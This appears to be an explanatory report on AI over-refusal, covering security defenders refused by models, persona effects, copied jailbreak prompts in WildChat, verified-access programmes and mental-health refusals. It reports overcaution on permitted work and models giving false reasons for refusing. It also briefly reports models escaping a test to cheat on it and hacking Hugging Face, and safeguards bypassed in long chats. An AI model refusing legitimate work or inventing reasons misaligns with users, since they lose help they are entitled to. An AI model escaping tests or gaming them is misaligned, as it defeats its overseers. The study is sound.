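| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that the websites are consistently stricter, but their results don't support a claim that strong. The human raters saw a difference in very few pairs, and a split of six to four or three to one could easily be chance. The same is true of GPT-4o's figures, and only Claude's show a large gap.

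A fourth method, which used a classifier to label each reply as moderated or not, gave mixed results. The classifier labelled 86% of replies from ChatGPT's website as moderated, but only 26% of those from its API. For Gemini, the API's share was higher, at 89% compared with 78% for the website.

The judges may also have been reacting to the length of the replies rather than to moderation. ChatGPT's replies on the website were about twice as long as those from the API, and a longer reply has more room for warnings and qualifications that a judge might count as restrictions. The researchers also collected only one reply per route for each statement, so some of the differences will be ordinary variation between attempts.

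The theory could still be true, at least for ChatGPT, but acting on it can be expensive. In *I am unable to use chat anymore, because the API will censor*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a fiction writer describes being blocked on the API over a sentence in which a man walks quickly towards a woman he loves. The writer was left with $148 of credit that was useless for their fiction. They had already connected their writing app to five providers because they had heard of such problems.

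### "It helps to say who you are"

Users also advise each other to mention their job or their reason for asking. The *Useless but Safe?* benchmark provides some support for this advice, but details about a person can also make a model more cautious.

*No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 personas defined by gender, race, religion or disability on 16 open-weight models. Each model was asked to do simple classification tasks from a persona's point of view, such as judging how offensive a Muslim or a non-binary person would find a text. The tasks were harmless, so every refusal was a false one.

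In several models, adding a persona made refusals much more common. On the offensiveness task, the refusal rate rose by 14 percentage points in Llama 3 8B and by 17 points in Qwen1.5 32B. Refusal rates also varied by persona. On the two tasks with sensitive content, models refused an average of 14.7% of requests that mentioned a Black person and 4.2% of those that mentioned an able-bodied person.

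The choice of model affected refusals most, followed by the task and then the persona. Later Llama and Qwen models almost never refused, whichever persona the researchers used, but the second generation of Google's Gemma models refused more than the first. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier work had probably overestimated the effect of personas.

The experiment doesn't directly test the users' advice. The model had to imagine the opinions of different personas, whereas users who follow the advice describe themselves. None of the personas was a nurse, a teacher or a security researcher. Evidence about professional claims is also mixed. In one competition for security defenders, requests that said the work was authorised were refused more often. The advice probably helps when the added detail makes a harmless purpose clear, but it is unreliable as a general rule.

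A related theory is that refusals depend on the information a system has about the user. In 2024, one ChatGPT user on Reddit suspected that the chatbot was stricter with friends who constantly tried to break it. No public evidence shows that this was true at the time, but by 2026 OpenAI did vary its cybersecurity refusals by account.

### Asking the model for the reason

Users can ask the chatbot whether any of these theories is right, but its answer may be wrong. One Reddit user asked ChatGPT why a filter had blocked one of four pencil sketches of foxes, and it replied that it didn't know. That was probably the most accurate answer available, because a model may have no access to a separate filter's decision. Another user warned that ChatGPT will otherwise invent a reason based on the prompt.

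The reasons that models give unprompted are not much better. In the Wikipedia study, GPT-4.1 cited the length of the text in about 70% of its refusals. When it declined to repeat a page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, one reason it gave was that the page was too long. Yet it had repeated longer pages in more than 380 recorded cases. A user who believed the explanation would shorten the text, but might be refused again. When Dai and colleagues shortened pages for this reason, GPT-4.1 still refused some of them and again cited their length.

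Poor explanations damage trust and make it harder for users to correct their theories about why requests are refused. On Reddit, some people who met inconsistent refusals concluded that developers were enforcing their personal biases. Telling users that an automatic filter stopped the request, and naming the general category it fell under, would rule out some of these guesses without revealing much to an attacker.

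### How tricks spread

Users can copy a prompt that someone else says works without having a theory of their own. The best public evidence of this is in *WILDCHAT*, by Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), who offered free access to the models behind ChatGPT to people who agreed to have their conversations recorded and published. Between April 2023 and May 2024 they collected about 1.04 million conversations and estimated the number of users from the 204,736 IP addresses they came from.

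Many of the jailbreak prompts in these conversations were exact copies of text circulating online. Zhao and colleagues counted 9,845 uses of the seven most prominent ones. The prompt with the most users was used 2,337 times by 531 people. Another was used 3,903 times by only 211 people. They used it about 18 times each on average, so it seems to have been a regular tool for them rather than an experiment.

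The user counts for the seven prompts add up to 1,297, or about 0.6% of the addresses in the collection. Some people probably used more than one prompt, which would make the true number lower. The count also leaves out less prominent prompts, so it doesn't measure how many people attempted jailbreaks overall. Because the service required no account, it may have attracted people who didn't want a company to connect such requests with their names, or who had already lost an account elsewhere.

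Copying prompts has a mixed effect on safety. It lets people with no technical skill try what a more experienced user has worked out, and one popular post can reach thousands of them. But the developer can read the same post, and hundreds of people sending identical text are much easier to notice than hundreds each inventing their own approach. Copied prompts are therefore a fairly good signal of which safeguard people are trying to get past, though they don't show whether that safeguard is too broad.

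### A precedent on Instagram

If a developer blocks only the exact text of a popular prompt, users can get around the block with small changes. Something similar happened after 2012, when Instagram blocked searches for several hashtags that promoted eating disorders and added warnings to others. *Instagram Content Moderation and Lexical Variation in Pro-Eating Disorder Communities* (Chancellor, Pater and colleagues, 2016), a study of 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014, found that users had switched to altered spellings of the restricted tags and that the spellings became more complicated over time.

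The communities that used altered tags showed 15% to 30% more participation and support for eating disorders. Their tags also expressed more toxic, self-harming and vulnerable content. So the material stayed available despite the restriction, and people who followed the altered tags found a more extreme version of it.

A selection effect could explain much of why the content was worse after the ban. People with a casual interest may have left when the familiar tags stopped working, leaving the most committed users to invent and learn new ones. In that case the average post would become more extreme even if nobody's behaviour changed, and the ban might have protected the people who left.

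The comparison with chatbots is limited. Hashtags bring people together, so an altered one is useful only if others learn it, and a group can form around it. A jailbreak prompt works in a private conversation, without any contact with the people who wrote it. Evading a chatbot's restrictions is therefore probably less likely to draw users into a more extreme community, except where people gather to exchange prompts. The two cases are more alike in the weakness of restrictions that depend on exact wording. Determined users will get past them, while less determined ones, including people with harmless requests, may give up.

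### Why people look for workarounds

People can use the same copied prompt for different purposes. One person may use it because a filter keeps blocking a legitimate short story, and another to see whether it works. Others want sexual material that the provider doesn't allow, and some intend to harm somebody. Ideally, a developer would respond to these people differently, for instance by fixing the filter for the writer and restricting the account of someone planning a fraud. To do that, the developer needs some idea of how many people are in each group, and the available studies give only a rough estimate.

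Sexual content accounts for a large part of what WildChat recorded. Three of the seven copied prompts have names that refer to erotic or explicit material, and they make up about two thirds of the counted uses. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 6% of all user messages in the collection, and 88.5% of the flagged messages were sexual. But the filter labels the content of a message, not the motive behind it, so messages from a romance novelist and from someone making sexual material about a real person could receive the same label. Many of the flagged messages may also never have been refused.

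WildChat probably isn't typical either. The same filter flagged about twice as many user messages there as in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another large collection of real chatbot conversations. It flagged almost none in ShareGPT, a set of conversations that users chose to share.

Most of the complaints that Gao and colleagues read were about blocked ordinary tasks, but people with a respectable request are more likely to complain about a refusal in public. The researchers also saw users post examples of blocked pornography, scams and hate speech from all six tools, but did not count them. Curiosity is the hardest motive to measure, partly because Kim and colleagues removed conversations held for fun or testing. None of these researchers asked people who had just pasted in a jailbreak prompt what they wanted it for.

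## Security defenders refused in a student competition

Chat logs such as WildChat rarely show whether the person behind a request meant any harm. A contest for security students removes most of that doubt. In the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student "blue teams" keep live systems running while a "red team" of professionals attacks them, all with permission. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 prompts that students wrote for AI models during the contest. All the requests were legitimate under its rules, so any refusal was a false positive.

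Defenders' requests can still look alarming. Scale Labs, a research group at the company where Campbell works, points out that defenders scan their own networks for weaknesses and take apart attackers' tools. One student wanted a program to try default passwords across a network, for a team try-out. That request alone gives a model little evidence about whether the student is attacking or defending.

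### How the researchers counted refusals

The study covered three models from 2024: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. A program searched each reply for set phrases, such as statements of inability, references to policy and warnings about misuse. The researchers counted three kinds of reply as refusals: flat denials, denials with an explanation or deflection, and generic advice without usable detail. They used similar searches to label each prompt by its task, its use of any of 11 security terms such as "exploit" and "payload", and any mention of permission.

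The program may have overcounted refusals. It counted a reply as a refusal if the reply called something "potentially malicious" or noted what it "could be used for", and a helpful explanation of a suspicious file might contain either phrase.

Three of the researchers checked 200 replies by hand and judged 35% to be refusals, while the program had flagged 50%. They agreed with the program on 80% of replies, which implies that about 35 of its 100 flagged replies were not refusals and that it missed about five real ones. Campbell and colleagues therefore call their rates upper bounds. But flagged replies were far more common in the checked sample than in the full set. If the same error rates held throughout, the two kinds of mistake would roughly cancel out in the full set, so the overall rate may be about right. Comparisons between topics are less reliable, because a reply about malware is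 more likely to contain the suspect phrases than a reply about log files.

### What the models refused

By this count the models refused 12.2% of the prompts. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%.

Prompts with at least one of the security terms were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for prompts without them. Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups as equivalent in meaning, but the groups contained different prompts, and a student who writes "payload" may well be asking for something riskier. The percentages also imply that only about 120 prompts contained any of the terms.

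The refusal rate was highest for system hardening, which means closing off weaknesses before an attacker finds them, at 43.8%. Malware analysis followed at 34.3% and vulnerability assessment at 22.7%, while the models refused no requests about log analysis. The result for hardening is odd because it is about as defensive as security work gets. The phrase search may partly explain it, since good hardening advice often mentions what a setting could be used for.

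The study can't show how much the refusals hindered the students. The researchers planned to compare each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but they report no result. Each conversation in the data also has only one prompt and one reply, so there is no record of which students rephrased, gave up or did the work by hand.

### Students who said they had permission

The models refused 21.8% of the prompts that mentioned permission (for example, by saying the writer was on the blue team) and 11.6% of the rest. Mentioning permission may have made the models more suspicious, but this is only an association. Students may have mentioned it mainly when they wanted something risky or after a first attempt had failed, in which case the models were reacting to the request itself.

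To separate these explanations, the researchers had an AI model rewrite the prompts without the mention of permission, and the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. If this result is taken at face value, the mention of permission accounts for about eight of the ten extra percentage points, and riskier requests account for the other two.

That is weaker evidence than it looks. Only about 5% or 6% of the prompts mentioned permission, so the fall amounts to ten or so refusals. The paper's appendix describes rewriting only the prompts the models had refused. If so, the rate could not have gone up, and some of the fall would be luck, since refusals vary between attempts. Campbell and colleagues don't report sending the refused prompts again unchanged, which would have shown how much of the fall was luck. Their most striking figure, a 50% refusal rate for prompts with both a security term and a mention of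 permission, seems to rest on about ten prompts.

In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment, though on criminal law. They gave four small open-weight models 1,000 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, each on its own and again after a sentence in which the user claimed to be a defence lawyer or counsel to a national supreme court. The request stayed the same, so its riskiness can't explain the results. Both claims significantly increased refusals in Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and Apertus, while Qwen 3 hardly refused anything. Gemma and Apertus even refused more often after a polite legal introduction than after an open attempt to override their rules.

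The effect was less consistent on real documents. Llama refused 18.8% of passages from Swiss court judgments in English without the supreme-court claim and 69.0% with it, but Gemma refused almost none either way. The main comparison also didn't test a neutral introduction, such as a sentence about the user's hobbies, so other features of the added sentence could be partly responsible for the effect. Still, the experiment makes it much more believable that the students' statements caused some of the refusals they received.

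Campbell and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model might react like this. A justification may mark the request as sensitive, or the model may have learned that people attempting jailbreaks often claim to be authorised. The study can't show which explanation is right.

### Similar meanings or forbidden words

The higher refusal rate for security terms seems to support the folk theory that certain words are forbidden. Campbell and colleagues tested this by turning each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They trained a classifier to predict refusals from the embeddings alone.

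They measured its accuracy by AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen refused prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen accepted one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The embeddings scored 0.827, while the labels for security terms and permission together scored only 0.572. Refused prompts also tended to lie near each other. On average, 32.7% of the ten prompts closest to a refused prompt had also been refused, compared with 12.3% of the ten closest to an accepted prompt.

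Campbell and colleagues conclude that the models react to a request's resemblance to harmful material and don't simply match keywords. The first claim is well supported. The labels' low score is weaker evidence against keyword matching than it seems, because only about one prompt in twenty contained a listed term. The labels can't distinguish among the rest, so their AUC would be near 0.5 even if the listed terms had a strong effect.

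If refusals depend on how closely a request resembles a harmful one, swapping one word for a synonym should often make little difference, and defenders will have trouble however they phrase a question about an attack.

### What an unverified claim is worth

People usually explain themselves to a stranger whose help they need. If explaining makes a model more likely to refuse, honest users will learn to stop explaining. Nobody has shown that the students learned this, and with such noisy results many of them probably wouldn't have noticed. But security workers who use these models every day have many chances to notice, and they can tell each other.

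It would also be bad for the developer if defenders stopped mentioning their role and the system they are protecting. The developer can check those details against the rest of the conversation. Without them, a defender's prompts look more like an attacker's, both to the model and in the logs.

The obvious reply is that attackers can type the same sentence. A claim that costs nothing to make and that nobody checks should carry little weight, and a model that relaxed whenever someone mentioned permission would be easy to fool. This is a good argument for ignoring the claim. It takes more to justify counting the claim against the user, and the condition is easy to write down:

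odds of an attacker after the claim = odds before × (share of attackers who make the claim ÷ share of defenders who make it)

Suppose that one in 100 people making a request is an attacker, and that 5% of defenders mention permission, roughly as in the contest. If attackers mention it equally often, the claim doesn't affect the chance that someone is an attacker. If 40% of attackers mention it, that chance rises from 1% to about 7.5% for people who make the claim. Some extra suspicion could then be rational, although more than nine in ten of the people under suspicion would still be honest. The real figures can't be estimated from the contest because none of the people writing prompts were attackers. Extra suspicion would also become less useful over time, since attackers who noticed it would stop mentioning permission.

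*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes an alternative that depends much less on what users say about themselves. It rates a request on how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how much damage that attack could do, how much the answer would help defenders, how often legitimate users ask for such things, and how technically complex the task is. Saying that they have permission would not change any of these ratings, so it would neither help nor hurt users. The drawback is that a defender with an unusual and dangerous-looking task gets refused however good their reasons are, and the developer can help them only by finding out who they are.

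### Refusals by newer models

Models have changed a lot since 2024, so the contest's percentages are a poor guide to how often current ones refuse. The developers' own figures for 2026 come from tests with different requests, so they aren't directly comparable. In June, Anthropic reported that in cybersecurity tests of its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. In July, it reported that Claude Opus 5 had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model, but that rate covers harmless requests in general, not cybersecurity requests specifically.

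OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a test with much riskier requests, such as building chains of exploits (ways to take advantage of software flaws). The standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for vetted security teams, completed 95.0%. Most people would want the model to refuse these requests from an ordinary account, so the 1.5% doesn't measure over-refusal.

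Developers also have reasons to err on the side of refusing, because few will be penalized as heavily for refusing a defender as they could be for weak safeguards. According to OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers*, the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026, at least partly because of a report that users could get around their safeguards.

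The best-documented case from 2026 happened during a real break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company first tried to use commercial models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events left by an AI-driven intruder. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. The intruder turned out to be a group of OpenAI models that had got out of a test and were looking for a way to cheat on it.

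*The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), an article for Cisco's security research group Talos, says that the switch delayed the company's response. Hugging Face doesn't mention a delay, and says that AI let it finish in hours what would usually take days. It also says that the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. Few defenders can start running a large model at short notice, so Hugging Face's case is more typical of well-equipped companies than of defenders generally. Bianco advises keeping a substitute model ready and tracking how often the main one refuses. Those records would give developers far better evidence than complaints do, if companies were willing to share them.

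### Verified access

Anthropic and OpenAI both now run programmes that check a user's identity and then relax some cybersecurity safeguards. This makes a claim of permission harder to fake, and approved users don't have to argue with the model. The table summarises the levels of access described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and OpenAI's help page. Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

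| Level | Main uses | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming suspected flaws | Organisations and individuals |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Organisations |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Organisations |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Incident response, malware analysis, checking fixes | Organisations and individuals |
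| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Penetration testing, controlled vulnerability research | Organisations |

Individuals applying to Anthropic need a paid plan and a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. OpenAI requires individuals to be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and own a physical security key. For Red Team Access, Anthropic also asks for evidence such as professional certificates or a redacted test report, and it reviews applications for Specialized Access with the US government. It keeps participants' data by default to look for misuse. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that vetting is not expected to prevent all misuse, so other safeguards stay in place.

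Anthropic and OpenAI deliberately exclude some people. An October version of Anthropic's page lists reasons for rejecting an organisation, including that its main business isn't defence, that its identity is in doubt, or that someone could legally force it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. OpenAI bars members from putting Daybreak into products for their own customers, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model.

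Individual researchers get less access than organisations do. Daybreak Blue keeps the standard safeguards on OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, so an independent researcher gets fewer refusals only by using an older model, and even then the gain depends on the task. Blue removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol but not its trained refusals, and on OpenAI's test of advanced requests it raised the completion rate only from 1.5% to 2.0%. This is largely intentional, since most of those requests are meant for Red, but a researcher working alone can't normally apply for Red.

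A student in the contest could probably join Defense Access at the lowest level with a paid account, if they applied well before the contest began. Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days, which is quick for an identity check but too slow to help someone who is first refused in the middle of an attack.

Anthropic warns that even approved users may find permitted work blocked. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) reports industry complaints that, even after verification, the same request can get a full answer one day and a refusal on another. But approved users have a better way to complain. In an email published by Fintable (2026), Anthropic invites them to submit suspected false positives through a special form, and says that staff review each block and use the feedback to refine the safeguards. Because the company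 has already checked these users' identity and work, their reports are about as good an oversight signal as a developer can hope for.

The form collects nothing from people who won't apply. One of them, a software engineer, asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to look for easy security improvements in a product they were building. *Fuck your AI safeguards* (techtipsy, 2026) recounts that Claude found one flaw, which took a single line to fix, and then a safeguard stopped the work. Anthropic's rules allow people to test their own systems, and its October page lists finding flaws in one's own code as something any user can do without joining the programme. If the account is accurate, this was a false positive by the company's own standards.

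The engineer objected to handing over a passport, waiting days for an answer and possibly being turned down, all to protect their own service, when criminals can use models without such checks. The complaint about waiting is less fair now that the target is two days, but the one about the passport still stands. According to *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (Cornelißen, 2026), the engineer finished the job with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model hosted in the EU, and the blog post received more than 500 points on the technology forum Hacker News.

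## Refusals to people seeking mental health support

People who turn to a chatbot in distress may have nobody else to ask, whereas a security engineer who is refused can usually finish the job some other way. The chatbot can fail people in distress by turning away a lonely person with an ordinary problem, or by giving dangerous help to someone at risk of suicide. OpenAI has reported that about 1.2 million people a week express suicidal plans or intent in conversations with ChatGPT.

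*Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 53 people in the United States in August 2025 about such refusals. Of these, 32 used chatbots for mental health support and 21 were professionals, including therapists, psychiatrists and peer support specialists. Follow-up interviews covered six of the users and ten professionals. The study defined a refusal as any reply that failed, openly or not, to engage with a request as the user expected, so a suggestion to see a doctor could count.

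Only 13 of the 32 users had encountered a refusal while seeking support. The survey therefore also asked people to rate refusal scenarios taken from news reports and Reddit on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Professionals gave an average rating of 4.07 and users 3.64. Across both groups, people expected the long-term effects to be better than the immediate ones (4.07 against 3.49).

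The gap between professionals' and users' ratings is weak evidence that the two groups disagree. Individual ratings varied widely, and the researchers report no significance test. Users also rated scenarios that matched their own use of chatbots, while professionals rated a random selection. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit posts and news stories overrepresent bad experiences. This probably lowered both groups' averages. The interviews are more informative, and the researchers use them to follow a refusal through five stages: expectation, trigger, wording, referral and aftermath.

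### What users expected and what set off the refusal

Some users already saw the chatbot as a companion when it first refused them. One man got the idea from newspaper articles and from acquaintances who described their wonderful conversations with ChatGPT. He was angry when it wouldn't discuss something, because he thought a friend shouldn't limit what they talked about. Another user knew that safety rules were the reason a chatbot wouldn't help during an online conflict, but still felt "kind of betrayed".

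The professionals worried that nobody has settled what kind of relationship people have with chatbots, whereas their own profession took a long time to work out its boundaries with patients. Both groups wanted chatbots to explain their limits before a sensitive conversation starts. One professional compared this to telling her patients at the start that she must act if she thinks they may kill themselves.

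Users were especially hurt when the system misread them. One man mentioned that a single drink now made him tired, which hadn't happened when he was young. The chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He felt it was no longer on his side and began to wonder what would happen to the information he had shared. A woman who used ChatGPT as a spiritual guide was thinking about ritual uses of a prayer when it told her it couldn't break curses. She hadn't wanted it to, and its offers to talk about fiction instead insulted her.

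Developers' tests could easily miss false positives like these. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) acknowledges that most evaluations in this area have focused on emergencies, leaving a gap in what developers know about everyday conversations.

Users and professionals both suggested that the chatbot ask a question before it refuses. One professional considered a scenario in which someone asked a chatbot where to find methamphetamine. She understood the refusal, but she would have asked what the person hoped to get from the drug, since the reason might be unexpected, such as having a landlord who would take it in place of rent. Clinicians also assess suicide risk in steps and adjust their response to each answer. A chatbot could do some of this, though it would have to collect more sensitive information from people who may already feel watched.

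### Why one user preferred hard refusals

Users cared about the wording of a refusal mainly as a sign of whether they had done something wrong. One disabled woman, who talked to ChatGPT partly to save her limited energy for the people in her life, remembered feeling ashamed the first time it openly refused her. Yet she came to prefer hard refusals to soft ones. She thought soft refusals could feel gentler to newcomers, but over time she began to notice stock phrases in paragraphs that appeared to continue the conversation. This made it harder to tell what was happening and spoiled the voice she relied on for support. With a hard refusal, she at least knew that something she had said had triggered the system.

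She is only one person, but the experiments on wording could not have detected her preference, because their participants rated replies during a single session, whereas she had learned to recognise the phrases through long use.

She also liked the approach of Replika, a companion app, which she said apologises and explains that it is still learning to talk about a topic. Blaming the system's limits may well reduce shame. But if the app were following a rule, that explanation would be misleading, and a user who believed it might come back later expecting a different answer. An honest version could say that the app has a rule about the topic and that the user did nothing wrong by raising it.

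Professionals had a more serious concern about wording. One warned that a person who already felt hopeless could take a refusal as proof that even the AI didn't want to help.

### The case for referral and the complaint against it

Many refusals end by directing the user to a doctor, a therapist or a crisis line. The professionals generally supported this, citing the principle of first doing no harm. Nobody can predict how a person in crisis will interpret what a chatbot says, and one psychologist said the chatbot should therefore defer to humans at that moment. Another professional pointed out that a human helper can see the person, judge their mood and draw on training or on experience of similar trouble. The professionals knew that a referral could feel like abandonment. One said that a bare crisis number might seem like "the AI is hanging up on them". They still thought a referral was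 safer than letting a chatbot handle the crisis.

This argument is strong when someone's life may be in danger, because a needless referral usually does much less harm than a missed one. It is much weaker for the man who felt tired after one drink.

The users' main complaint was that the help they were offered was out of reach or didn't fit their lives. The disabled woman was reluctant to call 988, the US suicide and crisis line, because she feared a police visit and the line had once checked her location. Tang and colleagues note that crisis lines may trace a caller or send the police in some situations, such as when they detect an imminent risk. She also found suggestions to take a walk outside insensitive to disabled people. The man who mentioned his drinking said he already knew that doctors existed and felt "infantilized".

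By contrast, the man who had seen ChatGPT as a friend lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre. He later thought ChatGPT had been right to tell him to get help, and wished he had listened sooner. His case supports the professionals' view that a referral can be right even if the user resents it. It also supports the users' complaint, because he felt lucky to live so close to help.

These positions overlap, since users wanted referrals to services they could actually use and several professionals agreed that chatbots should suggest local options. One professional recommended asking whether the person would be more likely to call 988 or text a crisis service, because having a choice reminds people that they still have some control.

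### What users did afterwards

Some users later accepted the refusal, but not all of them felt better, and a developer's logs might not show the difference. The man who lived near the hospital came to think that ChatGPT shut a conversation down for a reason when he was getting too worked up, and he found this reassuring. The user who had felt betrayed let the matter drop and decided that the machine was just trying to be safe, but still felt that nobody could help.

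The woman who asked about prayer moved from ChatGPT to Gemini, which gave her some guidance, though not in as much depth as she wanted. This was exit in Hirschman's sense. It probably added little danger, because her question was harmless and Gemini is also a mainstream service with its own safeguards.

Professionals noticed that chatbots had no way to repair the relationship after a refusal. One described clients who feel betrayed when she has to report that they are suicidal, and who say they will never tell her anything again. She hoped a therapist could repair the relationship in a way that an AI might not. Another suggested that the chatbot check later whether the person had contacted anyone and, if not, encourage them to do so.

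### Chatbots' responses when a user declines help

*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) measures how often chatbots persist after a user rejects a referral, which the interviews can't show. The researchers ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. Each began with one of 15 statements about suicidal thoughts, which clinicians had written at three levels of severity. When the chatbot recommended outside help, the simulated user declined and said they would prefer to keep talking to it. The user also declined each further recommendation, and changed the subject to medieval history after the first reply without one or after declining ten times.

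The chatbots gave a referral in every conversation, and in 99.7% of conversations it came in the first reply. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, but the law doesn't specify what should happen if the user says no.

After that, the chatbots differed widely. On average, Gemini 3.7 Flash still recommended outside help after 9.94 of the ten rejections, and Claude Opus 5.5 after 0.01. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped recommending it after the first rejection in at least half of their conversations. The table shows six of them.

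| Chatbot | Still recommending help after ten rejections (% of conversations) | Asked about safety while the user was declining (% of replies) | Recommended help again after the change of subject (% of conversations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3 | 2.0 | 99.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0 | 97.0 | 89.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.7 | 99.2 | 54.7 |
| ChatGPT's default model | 0.0 | 98.4 | 34.0 |
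| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0 | 83.5 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 76.0 |

A chatbot could score low for persistence even if it later repeated its referral to outside help. The count ended at the first reply without a referral, so a chatbot that paused for one message to keep the person talking scored the same as one that never mentioned outside help again. Claude Opus 5.5 asked about the user's safety every time and returned to the referral in 76% of conversations. DeepSeek V4 Pro returned to it in 1.3%, which is much harder to defend.

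High persistence isn't obviously good either. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating the recommendation but rarely asked whether the person was safe. Nepal and colleagues say nobody has established how persistent a chatbot should be.

The study's most useful finding is that chatbots hardly ever asked why the user didn't want help. Of 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek outside help, only 173, or 2%, asked what was stopping them. Programmes that train ordinary people to help someone who is suicidal emphasise finding and solving such obstacles. If a chatbot had asked, the person might have said that they feared the police or had no way to reach a clinic.

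Chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. This may comfort someone who has just been turned away elsewhere, but it encourages them to rely on a system that can't come to their aid.

Persistence depended less on the user's level of risk than on which chatbot they used. On average, the chatbots kept offering referrals through 1.26 more rejections when users said they intended to act than when they expressed only a passive wish to be dead. Risk made more difference after the change of subject, when the chatbots returned to the referral in 68% of conversations with stated intent and 40% of those with a passive wish.

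The researchers compared five pairs of consecutive model versions, and the newer version persisted less in every pair. In OpenAI's two pairs, average persistence fell by about half. The study can't show why persistence fell. The simulated users repeated the same lines and never explained themselves. The researchers also accessed the models through their APIs, so people using the consumer apps may get different replies.

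### Repeating the same refusal

Repetition can also make a conversation break down. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 2,980 generated conversations between simulated users and five older models, of which GPT-4o was the most capable. Most of the topics involved wrongdoing such as theft, and the study didn't focus on mental health crises. One recurring failure was "refusal looping", in which a model repeated the same policy statement while the user grew more upset. The researchers conclude that this leads to an "interactional dead end", where the user escalates or stops taking part. They recommend that a model follow a refusal by acknowledging what the person has said and offering a way to continue.

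The study provides better evidence for the loop than for its effect on users. In half of the conversations, the researchers instructed the simulated users to become angrier and then disengage, so the study can't show that repeated refusals cause real people to do either. However, the professionals' remarks about abandonment make these effects plausible for people in distress.

### Safeguards in long conversations

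Safeguards may also stop working as a conversation continues. Court filings allege that some users got past ChatGPT's self-harm safeguards and received responses the safeguards should have prevented. Edwards (2025) reported on a suit by the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after extensive conversations with ChatGPT. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal organisation, announced three new suits against OpenAI in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

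These are allegations, but OpenAI has acknowledged a general weakness of this sort. Its *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have stopped. Someone could therefore get past a safeguard unintentionally by continuing to talk.

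OpenAI has since added safety routing and, in October 2025, updated ChatGPT's default model after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards.

The change most relevant to long conversations came in May 2026. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. It reports that its updates improved safe responses by 50% in tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm. Without a starting rate, that could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%, and the second would leave far fewer failures.

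That month OpenAI also introduced Trusted Contact, which lets users choose an adult whom ChatGPT may alert. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, automated systems look for signs of serious danger, and trained staff review each case before ChatGPT sends a brief notification. This connects some users with a person they know instead of a general hotline. But *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* (Chatterjee, 2026) reported that the setup might be difficult for someone already in crisis. The contact must also accept an invitation before the feature works, so it mainly helps people who plan ahead.

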